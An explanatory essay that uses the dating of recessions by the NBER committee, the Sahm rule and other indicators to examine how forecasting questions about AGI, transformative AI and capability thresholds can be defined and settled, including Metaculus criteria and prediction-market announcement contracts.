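# Resolving forecasts about AI milestones that are only recognized in hindsight

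## What makes a milestone visible only in hindsight?

For some thresholds, people agree only months or years later that they were crossed and roughly when. Recessions are a familiar example. Several thresholds in artificial intelligence (AI), such as the arrival of a system about as capable as a person, may follow the same pattern. That would be a problem for anyone who has published a forecast, signed a contract or drafted a law that depends on the date.

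The US recession that began at the end of 2007 was not formally declared until December 2008. The generally recognized arbiter of recession dates, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?*, is a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, the committee stated that economic activity had peaked in December 2007 and that the economy had been in recession since. Yet the most-watched statistic, gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of national output), had grown in the first half of 2008. On the figures available that December, which IndustryWeek reported in *Officially, U.S. in Recession Since December 2007*, GDP shrank at a 0.2% pace in the last quarter of 2007, grew at 0.8% and then 2.8% in the next two quarters,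 and shrank by 0.5% in the third quarter of 2008.

The event date is when the crossing happened, as later judged, since people can only know that date through somebody's judgment. The recognition date is when the responsible body states that the crossing happened. The recognition lag is the time between the two dates, which is twelve months here.

### Three causes of lag

Part of the delay comes from late data. Agencies need time to compile statistics and then revise them, and NBER's dating committee waits for the standard revisions before it assigns a date, according to *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. In 2008 the committee also had two measures of national output, one built from spending and one from incomes. Without measurement error, the two would be equal and peak at the same time. Frankel, a committee member, wrote in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* that the income measure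 peaked in the third quarter of 2007 and GDP in the second quarter of 2008. Frankel noted that a simple-minded average of the two would put the peak at the end of 2007.

A milestone can also be visible only in hindsight because its definition requires a condition to last. NBER defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. One month of falling employment may be the start of a recession or a blip, and no measurement can show which until later months have passed. The NBER committee also has no fixed rule for telling a short interruption from a real turn, as the Jax Daily Record noted in *Declaring a recession*. If a criterion requires a condition to hold for six months, the recognition lag is at least six months, however good the statistics are.

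Some concepts have no sharp boundary, and the industrial revolution is the standard example. Hardly anyone doubts that it happened, and most accounts start it in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. The exact year depends on whether the start is the first mechanized spinning, the spread of steam power, or the rise in economic growth. The rise in growth has no obvious starting point either, because growth averaged under 3% a year and was remarkable for continuing for decades. Even with flawless annual output figures for every British county from 1700 onward, historians would still have to choose a starting year, because the phrase "industrial revolution" does not specify how much growth, in how many industries, for how long, is enough.

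Better data solve the first problem, and better data plus patience solve the second. The only way to settle a vague boundary is to decide what the word means, and that decision binds only the people who accept whoever made it. Recessions have some of this vagueness too. The committee's monthly indicators for 2007–08 peaked at different times from November 2007 to June 2008, and the committee uses no fixed weights to combine them. In the 1990 downturn, employment peaked in June and industrial production in September; *The business cycle dating process* called the official date, July, a "reasonable compromise". The arrangement works because nearly everyone accepts the committee's choice, and no body has that standing for AI.

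### Questions that someone has to settle

A forecasting question asks about the future in a way that lets someone later mark the answer right or wrong. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect probabilities or bets from many people and combine them into a single forecast. Each question has resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for settling it, and usually a deadline. The resolution is the official answer, which can be yes, no, a date or a number. If the wording proves ambiguous or the premise fails, the platform can settle the question without an answer, which is called a void resolution. If people dispute the outcome, it goes to an adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel, a vote or a program.

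The 2008 recession shows how a question's criteria can change its resolution even when the economic events are the same. The question "Will NBER announce by December 31, 2008 that a recession has begun?" resolves yes, because NBER made the announcement on December 1. With a deadline of November 30, it resolves no, although the recession was by then eleven months old. It also resolves no if the criterion is the popular rule of thumb, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, because in the figures published at the time, two quarters of growth separated the two quarters of decline.

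Writers of AI questions have no committee to rule on whether a milestone has been reached, so they need an operationalization, a measurable stand-in for the vague concept. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, observes that platforms narrow the target when they set the concrete, verifiable conditions they need. Narrower targets are easier to hit, so forecasts on these platforms probably come out earlier than forecasts of the broader thing people have in mind. The stand-in can also bring back some of the vagueness it was meant to remove. One Metaculus definition, which Andy Matuschak quotes in notes on AI timelines, requires a "single unified software system" and not a set of specialized parts combined, so someone will have to judge whether a system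 is unified enough to qualify.

### AGI, transformative AI and capability thresholds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed precise definition. OpenAI's 2018 definition was highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) exclude economic value because, they argue, an iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. They instead compare a system with a highly proficient, well-educated person on ten broad mental abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

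The same system can pass and fail at once under such definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 27% on the ten-ability scale. Matuschak called the same model a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matched or beat a typical well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. Further tests of GPT-4 would not settle that disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) connects the problem to the philosopher W. B. Gallie's "essentially contested concepts", terms that mix description with appraisal so thoroughly that evidence cannot settle disputes over them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that "human-level" leaves open which humans, on which tasks, with what resources, and that no advance in engineering fills those gaps. That is correct, but such gaps need not prevent a milestone from being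 dated. Economists date recessions even though they have no canonical way to weigh employment against industrial production.

AGI would be hard to recognize when it arrives mainly because its boundary is vague. Late data also contribute, since a company may have a system for some time before outsiders can examine it. Whether AGI must also be observed over a long period depends on the definition. Participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) noticed that a system that "matches or outperforms" people at valuable tasks could be one that is able to do so or one already doing so in the economy. A test could in principle establish ability within weeks, but performance across an economy takes years to show up.

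Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society or the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky in 2016, and forecasters often quantify it as, for example, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. All three causes of lag apply here. Growth figures arrive late and get revised, a single boom year isn't enough to show a lasting change, and the industrial revolution itself has no definite starting date. The lag could be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity, according to research cited by Sarma and colleagues, who warn that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Financial markets might provide an earlier sign. Economists expect explosive growth to show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, as Roytburg (2026) reported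 in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. But these rates reflect investors' expectations, and investors can also be wrong about the date.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. The usual examples are help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies of this type. Duration hardly matters for these thresholds, since one convincing demonstration is enough. Late evidence is a major reason a crossing may be recognized only in hindsight. A model may have the ability before any evaluator finds it, and laboratory tests may not settle whether it could do real harm outside the laboratory. The definitions are also somewhat vague about how much help to an attacker counts as dangerous.

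### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI will be neither unmistakable when it arrives nor quick to change the world. They wrote it after OpenAI released its model o3 and commentators disagreed over whether o3 was AGI. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had a milestone in the full sense because nobody can miss a nuclear explosion and the bomb changed the world almost at once.

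The argument starts from the effects people expect AGI to have, which are why it matters. A definition of AGI, however, has to describe the system itself, or nobody could check a system against it. The effects also depend on much that the system does not determine. Firms must build products, retrain staff and reorganize, and lawmakers must set rules. For electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the dangers depend on people's choices too, because capability belongs to the system but people decide whether to give it power. Nobody can therefore know on the day of release whether a system will transform anything, so a verdict that it is AGI "can only meaningfully be made retrospectively". If this is right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

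One argument is that each available kind of AGI definition has a problem. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world rather than a system. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on inner workings, such as true understanding, are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe, and machines have often passed behavioral tests like Turing's without working like a human mind. Definitions based on benchmark performance give developers a reason to build systems that beat the benchmark but do poorly elsewhere.

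Whether AGI can be recognized only in hindsight depends on how it is defined. If AGI means a system that goes on to have certain effects, nobody can confirm it until those effects occur. Hendrycks and colleagues define it differently, and a tester using their definition could date AGI to the week. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that such a date would do little to help a government predict what happens next. That may be so, but the date could still be known before the effects occur.

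The premise about slow diffusion is a contested empirical bet. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting jump in ability would invalidate most arguments about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in the original essay that they could be wrong about this. They called for early-warning systems for self-improvement and added that no definition of AGI captures self-improvement.

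Since then they have kept the core of the position but shifted the emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated it as a long causal chain in which benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling advanced AI transformative, expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly, and starting an organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward self-improvement for early warning of its effects. Earlier, in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organizational adoption. They were arguing for stronger defenses across society and against heavy restrictions on AI companies. Even so,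 the remark limits how far the 2025 argument reaches, because when the threshold is a dangerous capability, waiting for effects means waiting for the damage.

A more general reply is that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides. Britain had not industrialized in 1700 and had by 1900, even if its status in 1780 is debatable. People can even recognize a large enough change quickly. When economic activity collapsed in early 2020, NBER's committee dated the peak within four months, because the fall was so deep and widespread that it would count as a recession even if it proved brief. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related point about AI. Narayanan foresees systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, and the critic finds it hard to see how those would fall much short of AGI.

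The reply is sound, and how useful it is in practice depends on how long the gray zone lasts. Call *a* the date on which a system first meets some serious definition of AGI, and *b* the date on which systems have met them all. The question "AGI by date *T*?" has an undisputed answer if *T* falls before *a* (no) or after *b* (yes). In between, the answer depends on the definition. For recessions the gray zone lasts months. For AGI it is already longer, because AI systems are superhuman in some domains and poor in others, so they meet different definitions at very different times. Matuschak's standard puts *a* no later than GPT-4, in March 2023. In June 2026 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* still found that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level on Google DeepMind's scale that best matches older uses of the term. Three months later the heads of Nvidia and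 OpenAI were saying that AGI had arrived, without naming a definition or a test. The gray zone has lasted more than three years so far, and many forecasting questions have deadlines inside it.

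## How are recessions dated, and what does the delay buy?

Recession dating is the best-documented case of a threshold that people recognize late. The NBER committee has dated twelve turning points since 1980, and economists have tried faster methods on many of them, so we can compare how much time each method saves and what mistakes it makes.

### How the committee works

NBER is a private, nonprofit research organization founded in 1920. It published its first recession dates in 1929, and the US Department of Commerce began reprinting them in 1961, without endorsing them. The committee took its current form in 1978. NBER's president consults the committee's chairs and NBER's board, then appoints members who are experts on macroeconomics and business cycles. Robert Hall, an economist at Stanford, chaired it for 46 years until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024, according to NBER. No statute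 defines a recession or gives the committee its authority, but the government doesn't publish a competing set of dates.

The committee dates recessions by identifying peaks and troughs in economic activity. A peak is the month when activity is highest before a significant decline, and a trough is the month when it is lowest before a sustained rise. The recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough, so it is a period of falling activity, whatever the level. After the trough of June 2009, payroll employment did not pass its previous high until May 2014, but the committee counts all of those years as expansion.

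The committee considers a decline's depth, diffusion (how widely it has spread through the economy) and duration before calling it a recession. A decline must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The pandemic recession of 2020 therefore counts even though it lasted only two months. The previous shortest recession, in 1980, lasted six months, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).

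Most of the evidence comes from six monthly series: personal income adjusted for inflation and excluding government transfers, payroll employment from a survey of employers, employment from a survey of households, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee has put the most weight on income and payroll employment in recent decades, but it has no fixed rule for which series to consult or how to weight them.

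The committee used that freedom in 2020. It normally gives little weight to claims for unemployment insurance, because the monthly employment figures are more reliable. But those figures describe the week or pay period that contains the 12th of the month, and in March 2020 the surge in claims came after that, so the committee turned to the claims data. It also noticed that the employer survey counts workers on paid furlough as employed, and checked the household survey, which leaves them out. A formula written in 2019 would probably not have accounted for either problem.

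The 1990 recession was hard to date because the indicators disagreed. A broad slowdown had begun in the spring, and industries such as carmaking contracted sharply after oil prices jumped in August. Hall explained in *The business cycle dating process* that the committee gave priority to income and employment because they cover every sector. Goods production stayed strong for two more months, but the committee did not treat that as a reason to move the date.

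### Twelve rulings

There is no timing rule either. The committee waits until it has no doubt that a turning point exists and has enough revised data to date it. These are its rulings since 1980, with lags in months:

| Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
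| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

The committee announces peaks an average of 7.3 months after they occur and troughs an average of 15.2 months after, with individual lags ranging from 4 to 21 months. Two of the six recessions ended before the committee announced that they had begun. The 1990 recession ended in March 1991, a month before its announcement, and the pandemic recession ended in April 2020, two months before its announcement. The 2001 announcement came in the recession's last month. Only the long recessions of 1981–82 and 2007–09 had more than two months left when the committee announced them.

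Troughs take longer to date because the committee must wait until activity has risen so far that another fall would count as a new recession. Hall described the difficulty in October 1991, seven months after what turned out to be the trough. Income, sales, employment and industrial production were still well below their July 1990 levels, and employment was hardly above its low. If the economy had turned down again, the trough might have moved to late 1991 or 1992, so the committee waited another fourteen months to date it.

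The committee is similarly cautious about peaks, waiting to declare one until even an immediate rebound would count as a new expansion. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists a memo from January 7, 2008, that set out the definition of a recession. The committee took another eleven months to rule that a recession had begun and that January was its first month.

### What waiting buys, and what it costs

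The committee has not changed any announced date since 1978, although NBER revised some of its dates before then. Waiting helps because early statistics can be revised substantially. In September 2026, one release revised real personal income less transfers, one of the two series the committee weighs most. In the earlier figures, the series was still below its January 2025 level, so anyone ruling on them would have seen stagnation. The new figures, which used a revised price index, put it 1.6% above that level, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026).

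Official figures showed a recession in Britain in 2011–12, and politicians and researchers referred to it in good faith until new GDP data removed it from the record in June 2013. Jeffrey Frankel, then a member of the NBER committee, used this example in The Jordan Times' *What's in a recession?* (2020) to explain why the committee tries to be definitive and leaves real-time calls to others.

An unbroken record is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Nobody has an independent list of true peaks to compare with the committee's, since the event date is the date that later judgment settles on. The record also covers only twelve rulings, and a committee whose dates needed correction one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of making twelve without a correction. The practical benefit is easier to establish, since nobody who relied on an announced date has had to undo a result because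 the committee changed its mind.

Because of the delay, the announcement usually comes too late to guide policy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2008 that officials who hope to soften a recession cannot wait for the official declaration. That year, a stimulus act became law on February 13, and most payments under it went out between May and July, months before the committee's announcement in December. The committee can be slow partly because so few decisions have to wait for it.

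### Two quarters of falling GDP

The two-quarter rule is the best-known alternative. Frankel notes that most other advanced economies use it, although the Japanese government and private committees for the euro area, Canada, Spain and Brazil look at more indicators. The rule is simple and public, and it leaves nothing to discretion.

The two-quarter rule is not especially fast, however. If output starts to fall in January, the second quarter of decline ends in June and the first estimate for that quarter appears in late July. The rule therefore takes about seven months to confirm a recession, close to the committee's average for peaks. In 2020 it was slower than the committee, which made its announcement on June 8, when the second-quarter GDP figures were not due until July 30.

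The rule also misses some recessions and flags false ones. It misses the 2001 recession because the two quarters in which US GDP fell that year were not consecutive. Frankel observes that nobody accepts the implication that the 1990s expansion lasted 201 months, until December 2007.

In 2022 the two-quarter rule produced the opposite error. That July, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes US GDP, reported that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the second. A forecasting question that used the rule would have resolved yes that summer. But employers were adding hundreds of thousands of jobs a month, and the committee never declared a recession. NBER still lists February 2020 as the latest peak. In September 2024 the bureau revised the second quarter of 2022 to slight growth, which eliminated the two-quarter decline.

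NBER gives several reasons for rejecting the two-quarter rule. The rule sets no minimum depth, so two tiny declines would count as a recession. It also relies on GDP alone, whereas the committee gives equal weight to the income-based measure of output. The gap between those measures was particularly important in 2001 and in 2007–09. According to Frankel, a committee bound by the rule could not have made its December 2008 announcement until the GDP data were revised a year and a half later.

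### The Sahm rule

In 2019, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, designed a faster signal of recession so that the government could send money to households early in one. Her paper *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed making these payments automatically once unemployment had risen by a set amount. A rule that ties a required action to a stated condition in this way is a trigger.

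To compute the indicator for a given month, take the average unemployment rate over that month and the two before it. Then subtract the lowest such three-month average from the previous twelve months:

*S*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − min[*A*(*t*−1), …, *A*(*t*−12)]

Here *A*(*t*) is the three-month average ending in month *t*. The rule signals a recession when *S*(*t*) is at least 0.50 percentage points. Averaging removes some of the random monthly variation, and comparing with a recent low instead of a fixed level allows for slow changes in the normal rate of unemployment. The data are timely because each month's unemployment rate comes out at the start of the next month. The standard published series, Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, uses the rates as they stood in each month, so later revisions cannot create or remove a signal.

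For example, the July 2024 unemployment rate triggered the rule. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2024) reports rates of 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the preceding year, 3.60%. If the July rate had been 4.1%, the difference would have been 0.47 points, too small to trigger the rule.

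Even a formula this short can be worded in conflicting ways. Sahm's threshold is a rise of at least 0.50 points, but EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) describes it as a reading above 0.5 and says that exactly 0.5 would not qualify. A forecasting question would have to specify which version applies.

The rule would have signaled each of the five recessions that began between 1980 and 2007 before the committee announced it. Sahm reconstructed the signals from the data available at the time and placed them in April 1980, November 1981, November 1990, June 2001 and April 2008. The committee's announcements came two, two, five, five and eight months later, with the longest gap in 2008, when the committee was slowest. Since each month's unemployment rate is published early in the following month, the actual lead was about a month shorter, or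 one to seven months.

Faster signals occasionally give false alarms, triggering when the threshold has not been crossed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) counts nine recessions since 1960 and finds that the rule signaled each one by its fourth month. The rule also gave early signals in December 1959 and October 1969, before recessions that did follow, and a false one in November 1976. Daniel's *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024) credits the rule with 100% accuracy for every recession since the early 1970s, but that figure covers only the recessions it caught and leaves out the false alarm.

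The signal of July 2024 now looks like another false alarm. Sahm said on the day that she did not think the economy was in recession and that "this time really could be different". Output had grown at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of the year, and payroll employment was still rising. No recession had followed by November 13, 2026, when the Sahm reading was 0.00. The committee could still announce a peak in 2024, but it has never taken more than twelve months to announce one.

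Sahm had anticipated the likely cause in her 2019 chapter, which considered whether people entering or leaving the labor force might distort the unemployment rate. She concluded that the signal was remarkably reliable, at least at the start of recessions. In July 2024 the labor force grew by 420,000 people while the number with jobs rose by only 67,000, so unemployment rose without a fall in employment. Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024) compared the signal with those of 2001 and 2008, when growth in the number of unemployed people explained most of the rise in the rate. In 2024 labor force growth made an unusually large contribution.

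That explanation is incomplete, because the Congressional Research Service found that people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the past year's increase in unemployment, although layoffs remained below their pre-pandemic level. Some of the weakness was therefore real, but it was a mistake to treat it as a recession. The agency also noted that no theory says a half-point rise in the unemployment rate must mean a recession. The link is a pattern in a small number of past cases, and it can fail when the labor market changes.

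How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. Sahm's proposal called for first-year payments worth 0.7% of GDP. In 2024, that would have been roughly $200 billion, paid out while the economy was still growing. She also described a more cautious version in which Congress would settle the details in advance and the trigger would only start a vote on whether to pay. That version would be somewhat slower, but it would give Congress a chance to block payments after a false alarm.

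### Statistical models in real time

In *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (2008), Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested whether formal methods could do the committee's job. They simulated how each method would have performed over about thirty years, using figures for employment, industrial production, sales and personal income as they stood before revision, because today's revised figures include information that nobody had at the time.

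One method was an algorithm that searches the series for high and low points. The other, a Markov-switching model, treats the four series as noisy readings of a single underlying factor. It assumes that the economy switches between expansion and recession, and estimates the probability that each month belongs to a recession. A further rule has to turn those probabilities into announcements. In the version of the index that Piger maintains, three consecutive months above 80% have reliably signaled a new recession, and three consecutive months below 20% a new expansion.

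Both methods accurately identified the turning points in the NBER chronology, with no false alarms. They also identified troughs significantly sooner than the committee had, with the Markov-switching model ahead by more. Part of the committee's long delay at troughs therefore seems to come from its own caution, since the models could identify them from data available earlier. The evidence is limited, though, because thirty years contain only a handful of recessions.

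### The complaint that nobody can check the committee

Chauvet and Piger also summarized the standard criticism of the committee, which is that its members use different techniques and settle on a consensus, so outsiders cannot see exactly how they reached a date or repeat the procedure. Frankel acknowledges that a simple automatic rule seems more objective than the verdict of "unelected, unaccountable academic economists".

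The committee replies that it needs judgment because recessions differ. It counted the downturns of 1980 and 1981–82 as two recessions, partly because the main indicators had recovered so strongly in between, though some economists might have treated them as one long recession. NBER says the committee uses no fixed formula for such decisions and aims to keep the chronology consistent over time. A formula that required recessions to last at least five months would have excluded the 2020 recession, when employment and production collapsed.

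Outsiders can also examine much of the committee's work. It relies on public statistics, and its 2021 announcement named the eight economists who took part and explained how they had interpreted each indicator. Chauvet and Piger found that two mechanical methods, applied to four public series, produced much the same chronology, so outsiders can come close to the committee's dates even though they cannot rerun its discussion. The criticism is strongest for unusual cases such as 2020, where the answer depends on how much a downturn's depth can make up for its short duration.

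### What AI milestones lack

Economists who disagree about a recession usually use the same figures. Government agencies have published most of them monthly for decades, and nobody designed them to settle a particular dispute. No comparable data exist for AI milestones. Competing definitions of AGI require different measurements, and developers control access to much of the evidence about their own systems. Because researchers replace tests once models master them, few measures run long enough to serve as a common record.

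The committee can also draw on many past cases, since its chronology goes back to 1854 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020*, 2020). Sahm used past recessions to check that a threshold of half a point would have worked, and Chauvet and Piger used them to count false alarms. AGI and transformative AI have no undisputed earlier cases. Early warnings for dangerous capability thresholds are somewhat easier to test, because they can be compared with later findings for each new model.

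Finally, recessions have a standing body whose rulings nearly everyone accepts. That acceptance took time to build. The government decided to reprint NBER's dates 32 years after NBER first published any, and the present committee came 17 years after that. A new panel for AI would start without such a reputation, and it would be under more pressure if payments or safeguards depended on its rulings. A lag like the NBER committee's could also span several generations of models.

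Governments or researchers could try to create common measurements and a respected panel, but they can't create past cases of AGI. Anyone who sets a numerical trigger for AGI must therefore choose the number without a record of how often such triggers have been wrong.

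## How have forecasters defined AGI and transformative AI so that a question can be settled?

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, summarized by Sarma and colleagues, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Framing the same definition differently moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that the forecasts in its collection of published timelines define AGI and transformative AI differently, so an average of them mixes slightly different targets.

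Unlike survey researchers, forecasting platforms and betting markets have to rule on whether AGI has arrived, so they need criteria that somebody can check. Question writers have mostly used five kinds: batteries of tests, company announcements, economic statistics, expert agreement, and lists of tasks.

### Test batteries

A test battery requires one AI system to pass several unrelated tests. The idea is that a narrow system might pass any one of them but not all. The two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus take this form. The Metaculus user Anthony posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its original text. The harder question drops the word "weakly", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria in full.

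| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test at the level required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
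| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only one answer to each |
| Action | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
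| Human standard | A typical college-educated person can easily do all four | At least some people can do all four |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest for chatbots that offered a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in text alone. "Adversarial" means that the judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions designed to favor the human participants. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Learning programs failed for years at the video game Montezuma's Revenge because players score so rarely that the programs learned almost nothing from random play.

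Both questions also require a "single unified software system". The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a test problem or identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car.

A battery with these rules is as slow as its slowest part. Let *t*₁ to *t*₄ be the dates on which any AI system first meets each of the four conditions. If someone settles the question correctly, its answer *T* satisfies

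*T* ≥ max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄)

and the requirement of a unified system can push *T* later still. Suppose a chatbot meets three of the harder conditions in 2027 and a separate robot assembles the model car in 2028. All four skills then exist, but the question stays open until one system has them all.

Someone also has to run the tests, and a company has little commercial reason to test its best model on a 1984 video game, so the question writers allowed two alternatives. Either question can be settled by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. A vote by the question's author and two AI experts can also settle either one, though in the easier question only if people dispute the result. A question can therefore settle within days, without anyone completing the tests.

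The resolution date is the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if a panel decides only later that it qualifies. If a panel ruled in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be the 2026 date. The date would not be any earlier if the company had already been using the system in secret.

In about July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the easier question was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the harder question was November 8, 2030. By early December 2026, the harder question's median was April 15, 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

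In late October 2025, the two medians were October 17, 2027, for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one. By the following July, the median for the easier question had become only six weeks earlier, while the median for the harder one had become more than two and a half years earlier. Nearly all of the change in the harder question's median came after February 26, 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded it as April 2033.

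A system could meet either set of criteria and still fall short of what people mean by AGI, even though they often quote these medians as AGI forecasts. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities on its own, might satisfy the harder question. That market will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the Metaculus question AGI. In April 2026 it gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, although only a handful of people had traded, with play money.

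The criteria can also be too strict. A system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't assemble a model car would fail the harder question, even though it would be AGI by any definition that covers only cognitive work.

### Announcements by companies

It is much easier to check whether a company has made an announcement. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, both offer contracts that pay if a company announces that it has AGI. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet through which people can trade Kalshi's broadest version, gives the rules on its page *When will any company achieve AGI?* Any public or private company qualifies if at least two of the listed news sources cover it. The company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, in those explicit terms. Describing a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not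 enough.

On June 8, 2026, the prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI alone has one sentence of criteria, which requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI. The contract names OpenAI as the only source. In early April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

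Polymarket's rule is slightly looser. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records the 2025 version, under which an announcement by OpenAI or "an official representative" would have been enough, and a consensus of credible reporting could help establish that the announcement had happened. People traded $358,000 on that contract, and "no" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar in late trades. Metaculus' similar question about all major laboratories, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, resolved no.

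In late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* has the loosest wording, accepting a claim by a top executive such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman. In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman, the company's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). That remark would probably count under Manifold's wording if the deadline were later. It is a poor fit for Kalshi's broad contract, which requires an official announcement, not a personal opinion.

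Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter and declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). But he was talking about OpenAI's model, and Kalshi's rules require a company to claim the achievement for itself.

News outlets differed on whether OpenAI had made the claim. Newsradio WOOD 1300 and 106.9 FM's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed it, while Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the threshold.

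The event being forecast is the announcement itself, so when the wording is clear, these contracts can settle that day with almost no recognition lag. But they measure a company's willingness to use a word. A company might use the word early to impress investors, or avoid it for years because using it would have contractual or regulatory consequences.

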